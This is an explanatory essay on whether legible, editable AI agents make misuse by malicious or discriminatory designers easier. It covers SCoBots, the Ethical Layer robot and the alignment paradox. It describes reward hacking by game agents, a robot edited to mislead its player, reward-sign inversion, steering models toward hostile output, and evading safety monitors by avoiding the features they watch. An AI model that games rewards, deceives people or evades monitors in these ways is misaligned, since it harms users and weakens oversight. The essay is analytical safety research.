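# Interpretable AI agents and misuse by malicious or discriminatory designers

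## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a program that plays a video game, a warehouse robot, and a language model that can browse the web and send email. Most agents today run on neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's parameters alone why it chose one action over another. Some researchers therefore build agents whose decisions are computed from quantities a person can read, such as the distance to an obstacle. Others take an ordinary network and try to work out from its internal activity what it was responding to. The usual motive is safety, because a person who can see that an agent acts for a bad reason may be able to remove that reason.

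An agent is *legible* when a person can read off which considerations produced a decision. The worry is that legibility also helps people with worse intentions. The argument has four steps:

1. If people can read the parts of an agent that produce its decisions, they can edit those parts.
2. The edit works whatever its purpose.
3. Some of the people in a position to make such edits have harmful purposes.
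4. So legibility can help them.

"Can help" is a weak claim, since it is true of almost any useful tool and would hold even if the help were too small to matter. *Marginal risk*, the harm a technique adds beyond what its misuser could do without it, is a harder question. Opinions differ on it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), for example, holds that simpler attacks already dominate the threat.

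### Where the argument appears

Many machine-learning papers include an impact statement, a short passage on what the work might do to society. The one in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* contains a brief version of the argument. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built game-playing agents that decide through named concepts, and they present such agents as a way to find and fix misaligned systems. They warn that a malicious user could "utilize such approaches for aligning agents in a harmful way", but reply that "the inspectable nature of transparent approaches" will let people identify the misuse.

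The paper states the warning and the reply in one sentence each. Every edit it reports is a repair, so no experiment supports either one. The reply has some merit, since whatever makes an agent easy to edit also makes the edit easy to see. But someone other than the malicious user has to inspect the version actually in use, and a designer with something to hide has no reason to arrange that.

A year later, the same Darmstadt group repeated the warning almost word for word but answered it differently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested game agents on simplified versions of the games they had trained on. They write that checking that agents follow the intended goal could help prevent the deployment of agents whose behaviour departs from what "their creators" intended. Such a check is a good safeguard against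 accidents but not against a malicious creator, because an agent that does exactly what that creator intended would pass it.

Writers on language models make the same point about *dual use*, meaning that something can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Large Language Model Safety* that a person who can locate and edit fine-grained features inside a model can use that skill to align it with human values or to worsen its misalignment, for example by making its biases worse. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call such techniques "inherently dual-use". They note that methods that correct a false fact stored in a model can plant one just as easily, and that *steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by adding to or subtracting from its internal activations, can also be used for good or harm. They do not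 conclude that anyone should restrict the research. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) extends the warning to all steering methods.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) goes a little further, claiming in its impact statement that an adversary with access to a model's internals could push its outputs toward biased or deceptive content while keeping them fluent, "in ways simple prompting cannot". This claim matters because it concerns harm beyond what prompting already allows. Still, agreement among impact statements is weak evidence, because researchers write them to list conceivable risks, whether or not anyone has attempted the misuse described.

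### Goals, and whose goals

The game agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, that is, by trial, error and score. At each moment the game is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. Its *policy* is the rule that links the two, which Delfosse and colleagues write in the standard way:

π(s) = P(A = a | S = s)

The policy gives the probability of each action in a given state. A policy for the table-tennis game Pong might move the paddle up nine times out of ten when the ball is above it.

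The *reward* R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as it can over time. Rewards are easy to get wrong. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player's goal is to climb to the top floor and rescue a captured joey, but punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents trained on the score tend to stay downstairs and punch monkeys.

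A *misaligned agent* pursues something other than what its users or the public intended, and it can still score very well. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions have a correlation above 0.99. Delfosse and colleagues found that their agents had learned to watch the paddle. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

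Nobody wanted that result, whereas a malicious designer wants the agent to do harm. The word "align" can obscure this difference, because an agent that faithfully carries out a malicious designer's wishes is aligned with the designer but misaligned with the people who use it or live with its decisions. The definition refers to those people's intentions. A *designer* is anyone who can change the agent's goal, inputs, training or internals, before or during use. The "malicious user" of the impact statements is therefore a designer, since an ordinary player of a game cannot realign the opposing agent. A *discriminatory designer* wants the agent to treat people worse because of the group they belong to. For example, a lender might tune a loan-screening agent to turn away applicants of one ethnicity.

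### Reading an agent, and telling others what one has read

*Interpretability* covers the methods for understanding how a model reaches its outputs. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) retells the well-known case of an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies. Explaining such a classifier's outputs can show that it relies on whether there is snow in the background. *Mechanistic* interpretability is the branch that studies a model's internal mechanisms.

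*Transparency* means giving particular people information about a system. A bank is transparent to a rejected applicant when it tells her which entries in her file led to the refusal. Interpretability is one source of such information, but it doesn't guarantee transparency, because a company may understand its model well and tell nobody. Publishing all the code of a learning system may also leave citizens little wiser, because, as Weller points out, the system consists of both algorithms and data, and one may mean little without the other.

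Explanations also differ in where they come from. An explanation is *built in* when the system's decision procedure is simple enough to read and so serves as the explanation. One of the agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained steers right in a skiing game because the signed horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag exceeds 15 pixels, and anyone can follow that branch of its decision tree. A second method produces a *post-hoc explanation* after an opaque model has decided. Weller's example is an algorithm that cuts out the patch of a photograph that it estimates led a separate classifier to answer "beagle".

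An explanation is *faithful* if it reports the considerations the model really used. Weller adds that it must not hide important details, and likens this standard to the courtroom oath to tell the whole truth. In the game Pong, importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that weighed on an agent's decision, highlighted the ball and both paddles. Blüml and colleagues say such maps lead people to believe that the agent was attending to everything a sensible player attends to, when it was in fact using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball was. The maps included the paddle but didn't show how the agent used it, which a person correcting the agent would need to know.

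The same gap exists inside language models. Barez and colleagues caution that an internal feature can have a clear human meaning yet play no causal part in the model's later computation. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) warned that people might optimise explanations, "deliberately or not", to be plausible but misleading. A dishonest designer could deliberately produce the misleading explanations that an honest engineer would try to avoid.

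### Who the explanation is for

Weller separates several roles. The *developer* builds the system, the *deployer* owns it and releases it, and the *user* is a typical member of the group that receives it. An expert, perhaps a regulator, may also audit a decision, for instance after an autonomous car has crashed. When a firm hires engineers to build a shopping recommender and puts it on its website, the engineers are developers, the firm is the deployer and the shopper is the user. A malicious or discriminatory designer could be either a developer or a deployer.

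He lists eight types of transparency and considers six of them broadly good for society, so long as the explanations are faithful. These six include helping a developer debug a system, letting a user challenge a credit decision or a criminal sentence, and giving an auditor a trail to follow. In the other two types, the user is the *audience* of the explanation but the deployer is its *beneficiary*. A deployer may explain a decision so that the user feels comfortable and keeps using the product, or explain a recommendation so that the user clicks and buys.

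Such an explanation can persuade people even if it says little. Weller recalls a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which researchers asked to jump the queue at a library copying machine. When they gave no reason, 60% of the requests succeeded. That rose to 94% when they said they were in a rush, and to 93% when they gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". The result suggests that the form of an explanation alone can win compliance, though an auditor ought to be harder to persuade than someone in a copier queue, who has little at stake. Faithfulness alone does not solve the problem. Weller notes that one decision may have many faithful explanations, and a deployer can pick the one that suits it.

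### Discrimination: treatment and impact

Lawyers in the United States distinguish two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when an employer rejects applications because they come from women. A claim of disparate treatment depends on intent. *Disparate impact* means applying a rule that is neutral on its face but disadvantages one group more than others. A fire department that requires every recruit to lift 100 pounds may have a disparate impact on women, regardless of its intent.

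Auditors commonly measure impact with a ratio:

disparate impact ratio = lower group's rate of favourable decisions ÷ higher group's rate

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. If a company hires 50% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, the ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.4. The common threshold is 0.8, known as the "80 percent rule", which US federal guidelines on employee selection adopted in 1978. A ratio below 0.8 invites scrutiny but doesn't prove discrimination by itself, because an employer can defend a practice by showing that the job requires it, and courts have questioned the threshold as arbitrary since the 1980s. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact cases, but it left the statutes and precedents in place. The ratio is still useful as a calculation in any country.

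However, the ratio does not measure intent. Suppose a discriminatory designer lets an agent approve 50% of one group and 42% of another, and the difference is entirely due to ethnicity. The ratio is 0.84, which is above the threshold, but every applicant rejected because of their ethnicity has suffered disparate treatment.

Deleting ethnicity from the agent's inputs doesn't help much either. Weller describes this as a widespread practice with a known weakness, which is that a model may be able to reconstruct the missing feature from others. A feature that stands in for another because the two are correlated is called a *proxy*. For example, a postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity. A designer who picks the postcode for that reason has written a rule that looks neutral but has a discriminatory purpose.

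Discriminatory behaviour can also arise without such a designer. Weller cites a simulation by Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod in which agents could see one another's "tribe". Over many generations and across a wide range of settings, nearly all the agents came to cooperate with their own tribe and defect against the others, though nobody had designed them to. An agent's discriminatory behaviour therefore does not by itself show that anyone intended it.

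### Editing, misleading and gaming

People use "misuse" for several harms. A designer can edit the agent, like the lender who makes it weigh postcodes. A designer can also mislead others about the agent, such as by giving a regulator an explanation that mentions income but omits the postcode. An outsider with no control over the agent can study public information about it and use that to game it. Weller raises this last possibility for government software whose workings are fully public. Barez and colleagues describe a version for language models, in which attackers learn which internal features a safety monitor watches and write inputs that do not activate them.

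Only editing and misleading belong to the argument about bad designers. Gaming usually harms the designer, and an obvious defence is to reveal less. Secrecy is the wrong defence against a bad designer, because any hope of catching one depends on letting more people look. When a company publishes a model's weights, the parameters that make it work, any outsider can become a designer by downloading the model and altering its internals.

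## How does reading an agent's reasons let someone change them?

Someone who can alter a model's internals still has to find the right part to change. This is hard in an ordinary neural network, because thousands of unlabelled parameters may together represent a single consideration. A *concept bottleneck* is a layer that avoids this problem by making the model base its decisions on named quantities that a person can read. In an image classifier, for example, one function turns the picture into a list of concepts, such as an object's colour and position, and a second function turns the list into an answer. The second function receives only the list, so whoever controls the list controls everything the answer can depend on.

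Delfosse and colleagues applied this design to game-playing agents. They call their agents *Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents*, or SCoBots, because each has two such layers in a row.

### From the screen to a move

A SCoBot chooses its action in three steps:

s_t → Ω_t → Γ_t → a_t

Here s_t stands for the last few frames of the game at time t. The first step turns these frames into Ω_t, a list of the objects on the screen with each one's type, current and previous positions, size, colour and orientation. The second step applies a fixed set of functions to those objects to produce Γ_t, the relations. Some functions take one object (its speed, for example) and others take two (the vertical distance between them). People wrote all of these functions, so every number in Γ_t has a known meaning before training starts.

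The third step picks the action a_t. People can read a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions such as "is this distance greater than 15 pixels?", but a neural network learns this step more easily. The researchers therefore trained a small network to choose actions from the relations, then used an algorithm called VIPER to copy its behaviour into a tree. A person can find out why the agent moved by following the branch it took.

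They tested the agents on nine Atari games, training each version three times from different random starting points (seeds) for 20 million frames each time. For comparison, they used the same learning algorithm to train "deep" agents, conventional networks that work from the pixels. They report that the SCoBots did at least as well as the deep agents on all nine games and slightly better on five.

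### Removing a concept and rewarding one

The first editing operation is *concept pruning*, which means deleting concepts so that the agent cannot use them. A person can delete an object, one of its properties, an action or a relation function, or stop a relation function from applying to a particular pair of objects. In Pong, someone might remove the objects' colours and the score display, since neither helps to return a ball.

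The second operation adds a reward built from the concepts:

R_exp(Γ_t) = Σ α_g · g, summed over every relation g in Γ_t

Each relation g is multiplied by a weight α_g, and training adds the sum of these products to the game's own reward. A positive weight rewards the agent when g is large, and a negative weight penalizes it. Suppose the only nonzero weight is −0.01, on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball. The agent then loses 0.1 reward at every step it is 10 pixels away, so it will learn to stay near the ball.

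Both operations work through training. The researchers changed the concept list or the reward, then trained what they call *guided* agents under the new conditions. Someone who had only the finished tree could presumably rewrite a branch by hand, but the researchers report no such edits. Guided agents took about seven and a half hours to train on average, on a machine with one consumer graphics card. This takes little compute, but it does require control over the training.

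### Pong

The Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball with a small delay. The researchers measured the correlation between paddle and ball by running a random player for 100,000 frames and recording both vertical positions every ten frames. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle a more reliable signal.

The scores showed no sign of a problem. The deep agents averaged 16.4 points and the unguided SCoBots 17.2, compared with 14.6 for a human player. The deep agents' importance maps also looked sensible. But one branch of a SCoBot's decision tree compared the heights of the two paddles, which led the researchers to look more closely at how the opponent moves. They confirmed the problem by hiding the opponent's paddle while leaving it in play, which reduced both kinds of agent to random play.

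To fix the problem, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These agents could play both the ordinary game and the version with the hidden opponent, by returning vertical shots that are hard for the opponent to catch. Rewarding agents for keeping the paddle near the ball also worked, since agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent either.

The researchers deleted the whole object, which matters because deleting only the distance between the paddles might achieve little with a neural network. In a separate test, they removed all the relations and left only the basic object properties. The agents with decision trees did worse on six of the nine games, but versions that kept a neural network for the last step did noticeably worse on only one, because a network can recompute a distance from two positions. A model can recover a deleted ethnicity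 from a postcode in much the same way.

### Kangaroo and Skiing

To stop the Kangaroo agents from staying downstairs to punch monkeys, the researchers added a reward for progress towards the captive joey. Their code checks which floor the mother kangaroo is on and rewards her for moving left or right, depending on which direction leads to the route up. It also gives a smaller reward for moving up. The guided agents reached a level-completion score of 100%, while the deep agents and the unguided SCoBots did not complete the level.

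These are the average scores that Delfosse and colleagues report for four of the nine games:

| Game | Guided SCoBot | Unguided SCoBot | Deep agent | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.5 | 17.2 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 2,777 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −6,530 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Boxing | 69.0 | 97.1 | 90.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |

The scores are a poor guide to whether an agent has the right goal. Researchers often convert them to a human-normalised score:

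100 × (agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

For the unguided Kangaroo agent this gives 100 × (2,777 − 52) ÷ (3,035 − 52), or about 91, so the agent scores close to human level without doing what the game is about. In Pong the repair raised the score by only 0.3 points, so anyone comparing the two agents' scores would have missed the change.

The Kangaroo result is weaker evidence for the value of legibility than the Pong result. Anyone watching the agent can see it punching monkeys without reading its reasons. The guided agents also had a pruned concept list as well as the extra reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. The reward formula uses the positions of objects but not the decision tree, so a designer with access to those positions could give a deep agent the same reward, though the researchers did not try this. The experiment does show that a list of named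 concepts makes a reward easy to write.

Writing a good reward is harder. In Skiing, the player has to pass between pairs of flags, but the game rewards this only at the end of a run, so an agent struggles to connect the reward with the flags. The researchers first added a reward based on the horizontal distances to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. They then added a reward for speed, and the guided agents came fairly close to the human score.

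*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar problem in agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 with a learned reward model. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The model rewarded the agent for reaching the top rung, so it stayed there indefinitely. Anyone, including a malicious designer, can understand every concept in a reward and still misjudge what the agent will do to get it.

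### The same edits with a bad purpose

The researchers made only repairs, so this example is hypothetical. A designer might want a Pong agent that looks competent but fails in certain matches. The designer could delete the ball from the list of objects, keep the opponent's paddle, and train the agent as usual. The paddle's height predicts the ball's so well that the agent would probably still learn to play the ordinary game and might earn a normal score. It would fail against any opponent that stopped following the ball, such as the one Delfosse and colleagues built for their tests, which stands still after returning a shot.

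The designer could also reverse the sign of a weight in the reward. Changing −0.01 to +0.01 in the earlier example rewards the agent for keeping away from the ball. The size of the weight also matters, because the game's own reward still counts. A point in Pong takes about 60 steps. At a weight of +0.01, an agent that stays 50 pixels from the ball gets 0.5 per step, or about 30 over the point, whereas winning the point instead of losing it adds only 2, so the agent would learn to lose. At +0.0001 it would get just 0.3 for keeping away and would do better by trying to win. The sign is easy to get wrong by accident. The appendix to the SCoBots paper describes a Pong reward that grows as the paddle nears the ball, but the formula printed beside it is the plain distance, with no minus sign.

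A designer needs access to the concept list, the reward and the training to delete an entry or change a sign, but doesn't need any knowledge of Pong. Choosing *which* entry to delete may require that knowledge, depending on the designer's goal.

A designer who only wants the agent to fail doesn't need to read its reasons, and can instead disable concepts one at a time and keep whichever version scores worst. *Prism* (2026) reports a similar experiment on an agent that plays the board game Go through a concept bottleneck. The experiment replaced the agent's moves with random legal ones whenever a given concept was active, over 500 games per concept. Disabling concept C16, which was active in 15.4% of positions, cut the agent's win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Disabling C47, the most frequently used concept, lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. Frequency of use was therefore a poor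 guide to importance, but trial and error identified C16 as critical without anyone having to know what it meant.

*Escaping Local Views* (2026) found something similar in a team of agents that fight enemy units. Forcing one learned concept to zero cut the team's win rate from 1.00 to 0.00, and forcing it to one cut the rate to 0.30. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only ten episodes per setting, but the drop to zero is too large to be chance.

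The designer in the thought experiment wants something more specific, an agent that wins ordinary matches and loses others. To build it, the designer has to know that the opponent's paddle tracks the ball. The researchers learned this by reading a decision tree and then studying the opponent, and a malicious reader could get the same clue from the tree. So legibility helps a malicious designer much more with redirecting an agent than with breaking one. It also leaves the designer less to figure out, because whoever wrote the functions and named the concepts has already done much of the work of understanding the game.

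### Hand-picked concepts, clean inputs, simple games

People chose the concepts for SCoBots and which ones to prune for each game. They kept orientation for Skiing and Seaquest but dropped it for the other seven games. In Boxing, the guided agents averaged 69.0 points and the unguided ones 97.1, so pruning by someone who knew the game well may still have made the agents worse.

The choice of concepts also affects how much a person can do later. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that correcting some of an agent's concept values while it is running helps more, for the same amount of correction, when the concepts matter more to its decisions. The theorem covers only changes that make the values more accurate. False values would probably also do the most damage when the concepts matter more, as the Go experiment suggests,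 but that is an inference.

Object detection was nearly perfect in the SCoBots experiments because the software read the objects from the game's memory. A robot with a camera can't do that. To imitate a worse detector, the researchers made the software miss 5% of objects and added errors of a few pixels to object positions. Agents that used a neural network for the last step coped on every game except Kangaroo. The paper does not report the same test for the readable version, which uses decision trees.

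The games are simple too, and some of them still need concepts that SCoBots lack. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent must find its way through a maze, which a list of objects and distances does not describe. Repairing one fault can also leave others in place. When Blüml and colleagues tested agents on altered versions of their games, SCoBots lost the least performance, about 20% overall. Changes of colour hardly affected agents that work from object lists, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops. Human players did better on 13 of the 15 altered games used to compare them with the agents. An agent with readable reasons may therefore still contain many shortcuts that nobody has looked for.

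### What newer agents add

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) removes some of the manual labour by having the agent learn what its concepts mean. The meaning of "left of", for example, depends on the game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is relevant only if the player is on the same floor, while in the submarine game Seaquest a diver can be to the player's right at any depth. People previously had to write a separate definition for each game. GRAIL instead uses a language model to write a rough definition in code, which the agent then adjusts during training, with a penalty for straying too far from it. The policy combines readable rules, such as "go right if the agent is left of a ladder", with a neural network.

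In a simplified Kangaroo without enemies, GRAIL scored 3,625, close to the 3,683 scored by agents with expert-written definitions. In the full game it earned the highest score of the methods compared, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for the agent with hand-written concepts. Some of the learned concepts also no longer matched their names. "Left of ladder" became active for a ladder on a different floor, and "on ladder" was biased towards the top floor, probably because the reward there is so large. This makes editing less predictable for everyone, because deleting "left of ladder" also deletes whatever else the concept has come to mean. People or other software still have to supply the list of concepts, the rules and the object detection.

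Editing has also become faster. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can change the rules in a few lines of code. They can, for example, penalise punching in Kangaroo or turn bonuses into penalties. The second change is the reversed weight of the thought experiment, offered as a tool for testing. An agent that works from object lists can complete 100 million training steps in under 17 minutes on a single data-centre chip, and one that works from pixels takes less than an hour. Agents find the same shortcut in the rebuilt Kangaroo as in the original. These changes to the reward require a readable game but not a readable agent, so a designer could use them on an agent whose reasons nobody understands. The paper also mentions Kintsugi, a system by Cao and colleagues that comes closer to changing an agent's reasons, because it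 repairs the agent by directly editing the executable knowledge base from which it acts.

Rewards made from concepts have spread beyond games. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) builds models that predict which of two responses a person will prefer from named qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Labelling every quality in every pair would be expensive, so people provide only the labels that the method estimates will be most informative. A weight on helpfulness is as easy to read as a weight on distance, and in principle as easy to reverse, though helpfulness is much harder to measure than a number of pixels.

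Other work makes agents readable but offers no way to edit them. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, studied the long text records that language-model agents leave as they plan and use tools. They developed a scheme of 10 kinds of action, divided into 46 subtypes and 120 finer categories, and software that applies it to the records. In 100 records from SWE-Agent, a system that fixes software bugs, 29.5% of the labelled passages described carrying out an action, compared with 17.3% for HyperAgent, which does similar work. A developer could use such a profile to notice that an agent rarely checks its results, but not to find which part of the underlying model to change.

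## Does building an ethical agent make a harmful one easier to build?

The harmful edits to the Pong agent were hypothetical, but Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) made harmful edits to a real robot. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, they built a robot that helps a player win a game. They changed one line of its code to make it compete against the player, then changed the same line again to make it mislead the player. They concluded that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build.

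A story introduces the experiment. You are playing a shell game against a swindler, guessing which cup hides the ball. Your robot assistant, Walter, has X-ray vision and points to the correct cup whenever you reach for the wrong one. To do this, Walter's software has to locate the ball, predict that you will follow its pointing, and have some record that you would rather win.

### Two robots and two buttons

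In the laboratory version, two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall, shared a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. The correct button brought a reward and the wrong one a penalty. A red robot, which the researchers call "the human", stood in for the player. Only the blue robot, the assistant, had information about which button was correct.

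The assistant ran an *Ethical Layer*, software that sits on top of a robot's ordinary controller and can override it. About once a second, the layer went through three steps:

1. It generated five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button, or point to the right button.
2. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It inferred the human's target from her direction of movement and assumed that she would go wherever the assistant pointed. If the two paths came within half a metre of each other, it assumed that both robots would stop there.
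3. It scored each outcome and carried out the action with the highest score, provided that the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

The score comes from this function:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(d − t)))

Here d is the predicted final distance, in metres, from the wrong button. The researchers set β, which controls how steeply the score rises, to 10, and t, the distance at which the score reaches one half, to 0.25. The layer calculated one score for the human, q_h, and another for the assistant, q_e. One line of code then decided what counted:

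- ethical robot: q = q_h
- competitive robot: q = q_e
- aggressive robot: q = −q_h

Suppose the human is heading for the wrong button. If the assistant does nothing, she will reach it, so d = 0 and q_h is 1 / (1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. If the assistant points to the correct button, which is at least a metre from the wrong one, she will change course and q_h will be about 1.00. Stopping her half a metre short of the wrong button would give a q_h of about 0.92, so the ethical robot points instead.

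With the minus sign, doing nothing scores −0.08 and pointing to the correct button scores −1.00. Doing nothing scores higher, so the aggressive robot lets her walk into the penalty. All the predictions are unchanged.

The robots behaved as follows in the trials:

| Robot | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Does nothing, and she wins | Points to the correct button, and she switches |
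| Competitive | Goes to the correct button and blocks her | Goes to the correct button while she walks to the wrong one |
| Aggressive | Points to the wrong button, and she switches | Does nothing, and she loses |

This is a very small experiment. The researchers show three runs for each of the six combinations, eighteen in all, and give no error rates. That is enough to establish that the edit can work, which they call "hardly surprising". The bigger limitation is that the red robot, which stood in for the human, was programmed to follow the assistant's pointing, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would keep taking advice from an assistant that had just cost her money.

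The rules are also cruder than their names suggest. The score measures how far the robot is from the wrong button, not whether it reaches the correct one, so a competitive robot standing a metre from the wrong button already scores 0.999. The layer takes the highest score however narrow the lead, so the robot probably walked to the correct button because of a difference in the fourth decimal place.

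### Winfield's change of mind

In 2014, a radio interviewer asked Alan Winfield whether being able to make an ethical robot meant being able to make an unethical one. In *The Dark side of Ethical Robots*, a blog post about the experiment, Winfield (2016) recalls that the answer was obviously yes, but that he had not realised how easy it would be. He still thought the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, and that with driverless cars there might be no choice. As a safeguard, he proposed authentication, in which a robot would need a cryptographic ticket from a secure server to switch on its ethics functions.

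He and Vanderelst were less hopeful about this remedy in their preprint that year, judging it unlikely to deter determined designers or hackers. By February 2018 he had changed his mind about the larger question too. He wrote of the benefits, "Now I'm not so sure", in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018).

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), the peer-reviewed version, reports the same experiment but gives more thought to who might make the edit. It discusses three risks. An unscrupulous manufacturer might build in unethical behaviour, much subtler than Walter's, to exploit vulnerable customers. If the robot's ethics settings are adjustable, a user or support engineer might choose bad ones, so Vanderelst and Winfield recommend making those settings fixed. The worst risk, in their view, is that hackers might alter the ethical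 rules of an entire fleet of driverless cars and turn the cars into weapons.

They concede that hackers can also attack cars without explicit ethics, but argue that turning those cars into weapons is far harder. Explicit rules concentrate control over the robot's behaviour in a few lines, which they say makes ethical robots "uniquely vulnerable". This is plausible, but they did not test it. The experiment included no robot without an Ethical Layer for comparison, and the people who changed the line had also written it.

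The technical fixes are also awkward, and authentication is an example. In the paper's 2016 version, a robot that failed the authentication check would shut down. In the 2018 version, it would keep running without its explicit ethics, so an attacker could remove the ethics, though not reverse them, just by blocking the connection.

In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) respond to this argument that many machines with no capacity for ethical reasoning are also vulnerable to error and corruption, so refusing to build ethical machines would not solve the problem. They suggest that ethical reasoning might even make a machine more resilient, but accept that it might instead be a weak point, perhaps an especially weak one. They also warn that a corrupted machine that can produce convincing moral explanations might persuade people to accept its behaviour,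 a danger that the two-button game leaves out.

Winfield was still sceptical a year later. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a collection of short replies by people who work on machine ethics, he called the few lines of ethical code "a single point of vulnerability" and noted that only a handful of laboratory prototypes had explicit ethics at the time, and no robots in real-world use. Poulsen, in the same collection, denied that possible misuse was a good reason to stop the research, since people raise that worry about every new technology. He is right that the worry is common, but Winfield objected more specifically that this design makes misuse unusually easy.

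### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, make a similar argument about language models. They say that aligning a model involves giving it a better sense of good and bad. Once training has separated that distinction from everything else the model represents, someone may be able to flip it without changing the rest of the model's behaviour, which they call "sign-inversion". The paradox is that better alignment makes the separation cleaner, and so may make the distinction easier to flip.

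They describe three ways to exploit it. An adversary with access to the model's internals could use steering. In their example, a question about Vladimir Putin can get a neutral or a favourable answer, and the internal states just before the two answers differ by a roughly constant amount:

v⁺(x) ≈ v(x) + c

Here x is the question, v(x) is the model's internal state before a neutral answer, v⁺(x) is its state before a favourable one, and c is a list of numbers that is the same for every question. Adding c pushes the model towards favourable answers, and subtracting it pushes towards hostile ones. West and Aydin illustrate the paradox with a drawing in which the good and bad states of a strongly aligned model form separate clusters, so the shift reliably moves the model from one to the other. The clusters overlap in a weakly aligned model, and the same shift often fails to produce a bad answer.

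An adversary without that access could write prompts that pressure the model into playing a bad character. West and Aydin cite a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues that a long enough prompt can amplify any misalignment left in a model. They argue that removing that remaining misalignment would further sharpen the model's sense of good and bad, and so make such prompts more effective.

The adversary could also leave the model unchanged and have a second model rewrite its answers to suit other values. This threat is real but is the weakest illustration of the paradox, because the second model does the misaligning and an adversary with a badly aligned model could ask for the slanted text directly. Better alignment helps the adversary here only because a well-aligned model is good at correcting slanted text, which provides better examples for training the second model.

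The article is an opinion piece and reports no experiments. No formal reply seems to have appeared, but other research bears on its premises. A test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) fits well with the premise that knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad. When GPT-5.2 was told to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, it chose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions less than 1% of the time. When asked to indicate what a misaligned model would choose, it picked those answers 99% of the time. The model therefore knew which answers were misaligned, but answering a question about bad behaviour is different from behaving badly.

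The premise that cleaner separation makes inversion easier has less support. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares how well steering works on many behaviours. Deception and power-seeking were among the easiest to amplify, as West and Aydin would expect. But the distance between a model's states with and without a behaviour did not predict how well steering worked, and the direction of the shift mattered far more. This test is not decisive, because two clusters can be close together without overlapping, and because it compared different behaviours. A better test would measure how easily the same model inverts at successive stages of alignment training.

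West and Aydin later gave a different explanation with Cyron and colleagues in *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025). They argue that models are easy to misalign because developers add values only after the model has acquired its abilities, and they propose building the values in from the start. If the problem is that alignment is too shallow, better alignment could make models harder to invert. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) sets the goal of making models that people can still steer in helpful directions but that are harder to steer towards deception. Whether or not anyone achieves this goal, it makes sense only if the paradox is a tendency of current methods rather than inevitable.

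### Knowledge, a minus sign and permission to write it

Walter's transformation required knowledge about the player, a value function that someone could invert, and a person able to rewrite the code.

The strongest case for a link between ethical and unethical robots is that they need the same knowledge. To mislead the player, the aggressive robot has to predict where she is going and whether she will follow its arm, and distinguish good outcomes for her from bad ones. The ethical robot has to do the same. Vanderelst and Winfield expect future ethical robots to need a basic understanding of people's weaknesses, desires and emotions, which would be just as useful to a manipulator.

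But designers have many other reasons to build knowledge that predicts what people will do. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk whether or not it has an Ethical Layer, and shops want to predict what their customers will buy. If ethical robots were abandoned, bad designers would lose only the knowledge that nobody else was going to produce.

The value function makes the robot's purpose easy to invert. The Ethical Layer separates prediction from evaluation, and evaluation produces a single number, so a minus sign can reverse the robot's purpose without making it less competent. The two-button game makes this look more powerful than it usually would be, because the other button gives the player the worst outcome. In a more complicated setting, a robot that pursued the exact opposite of good might do harm too conspicuously to be useful to anyone. Even in the game, as Vanderelst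 and Winfield point out, the aggressive robot gains nothing for itself or its maker. A manufacturer who wanted money would have to write a different objective.

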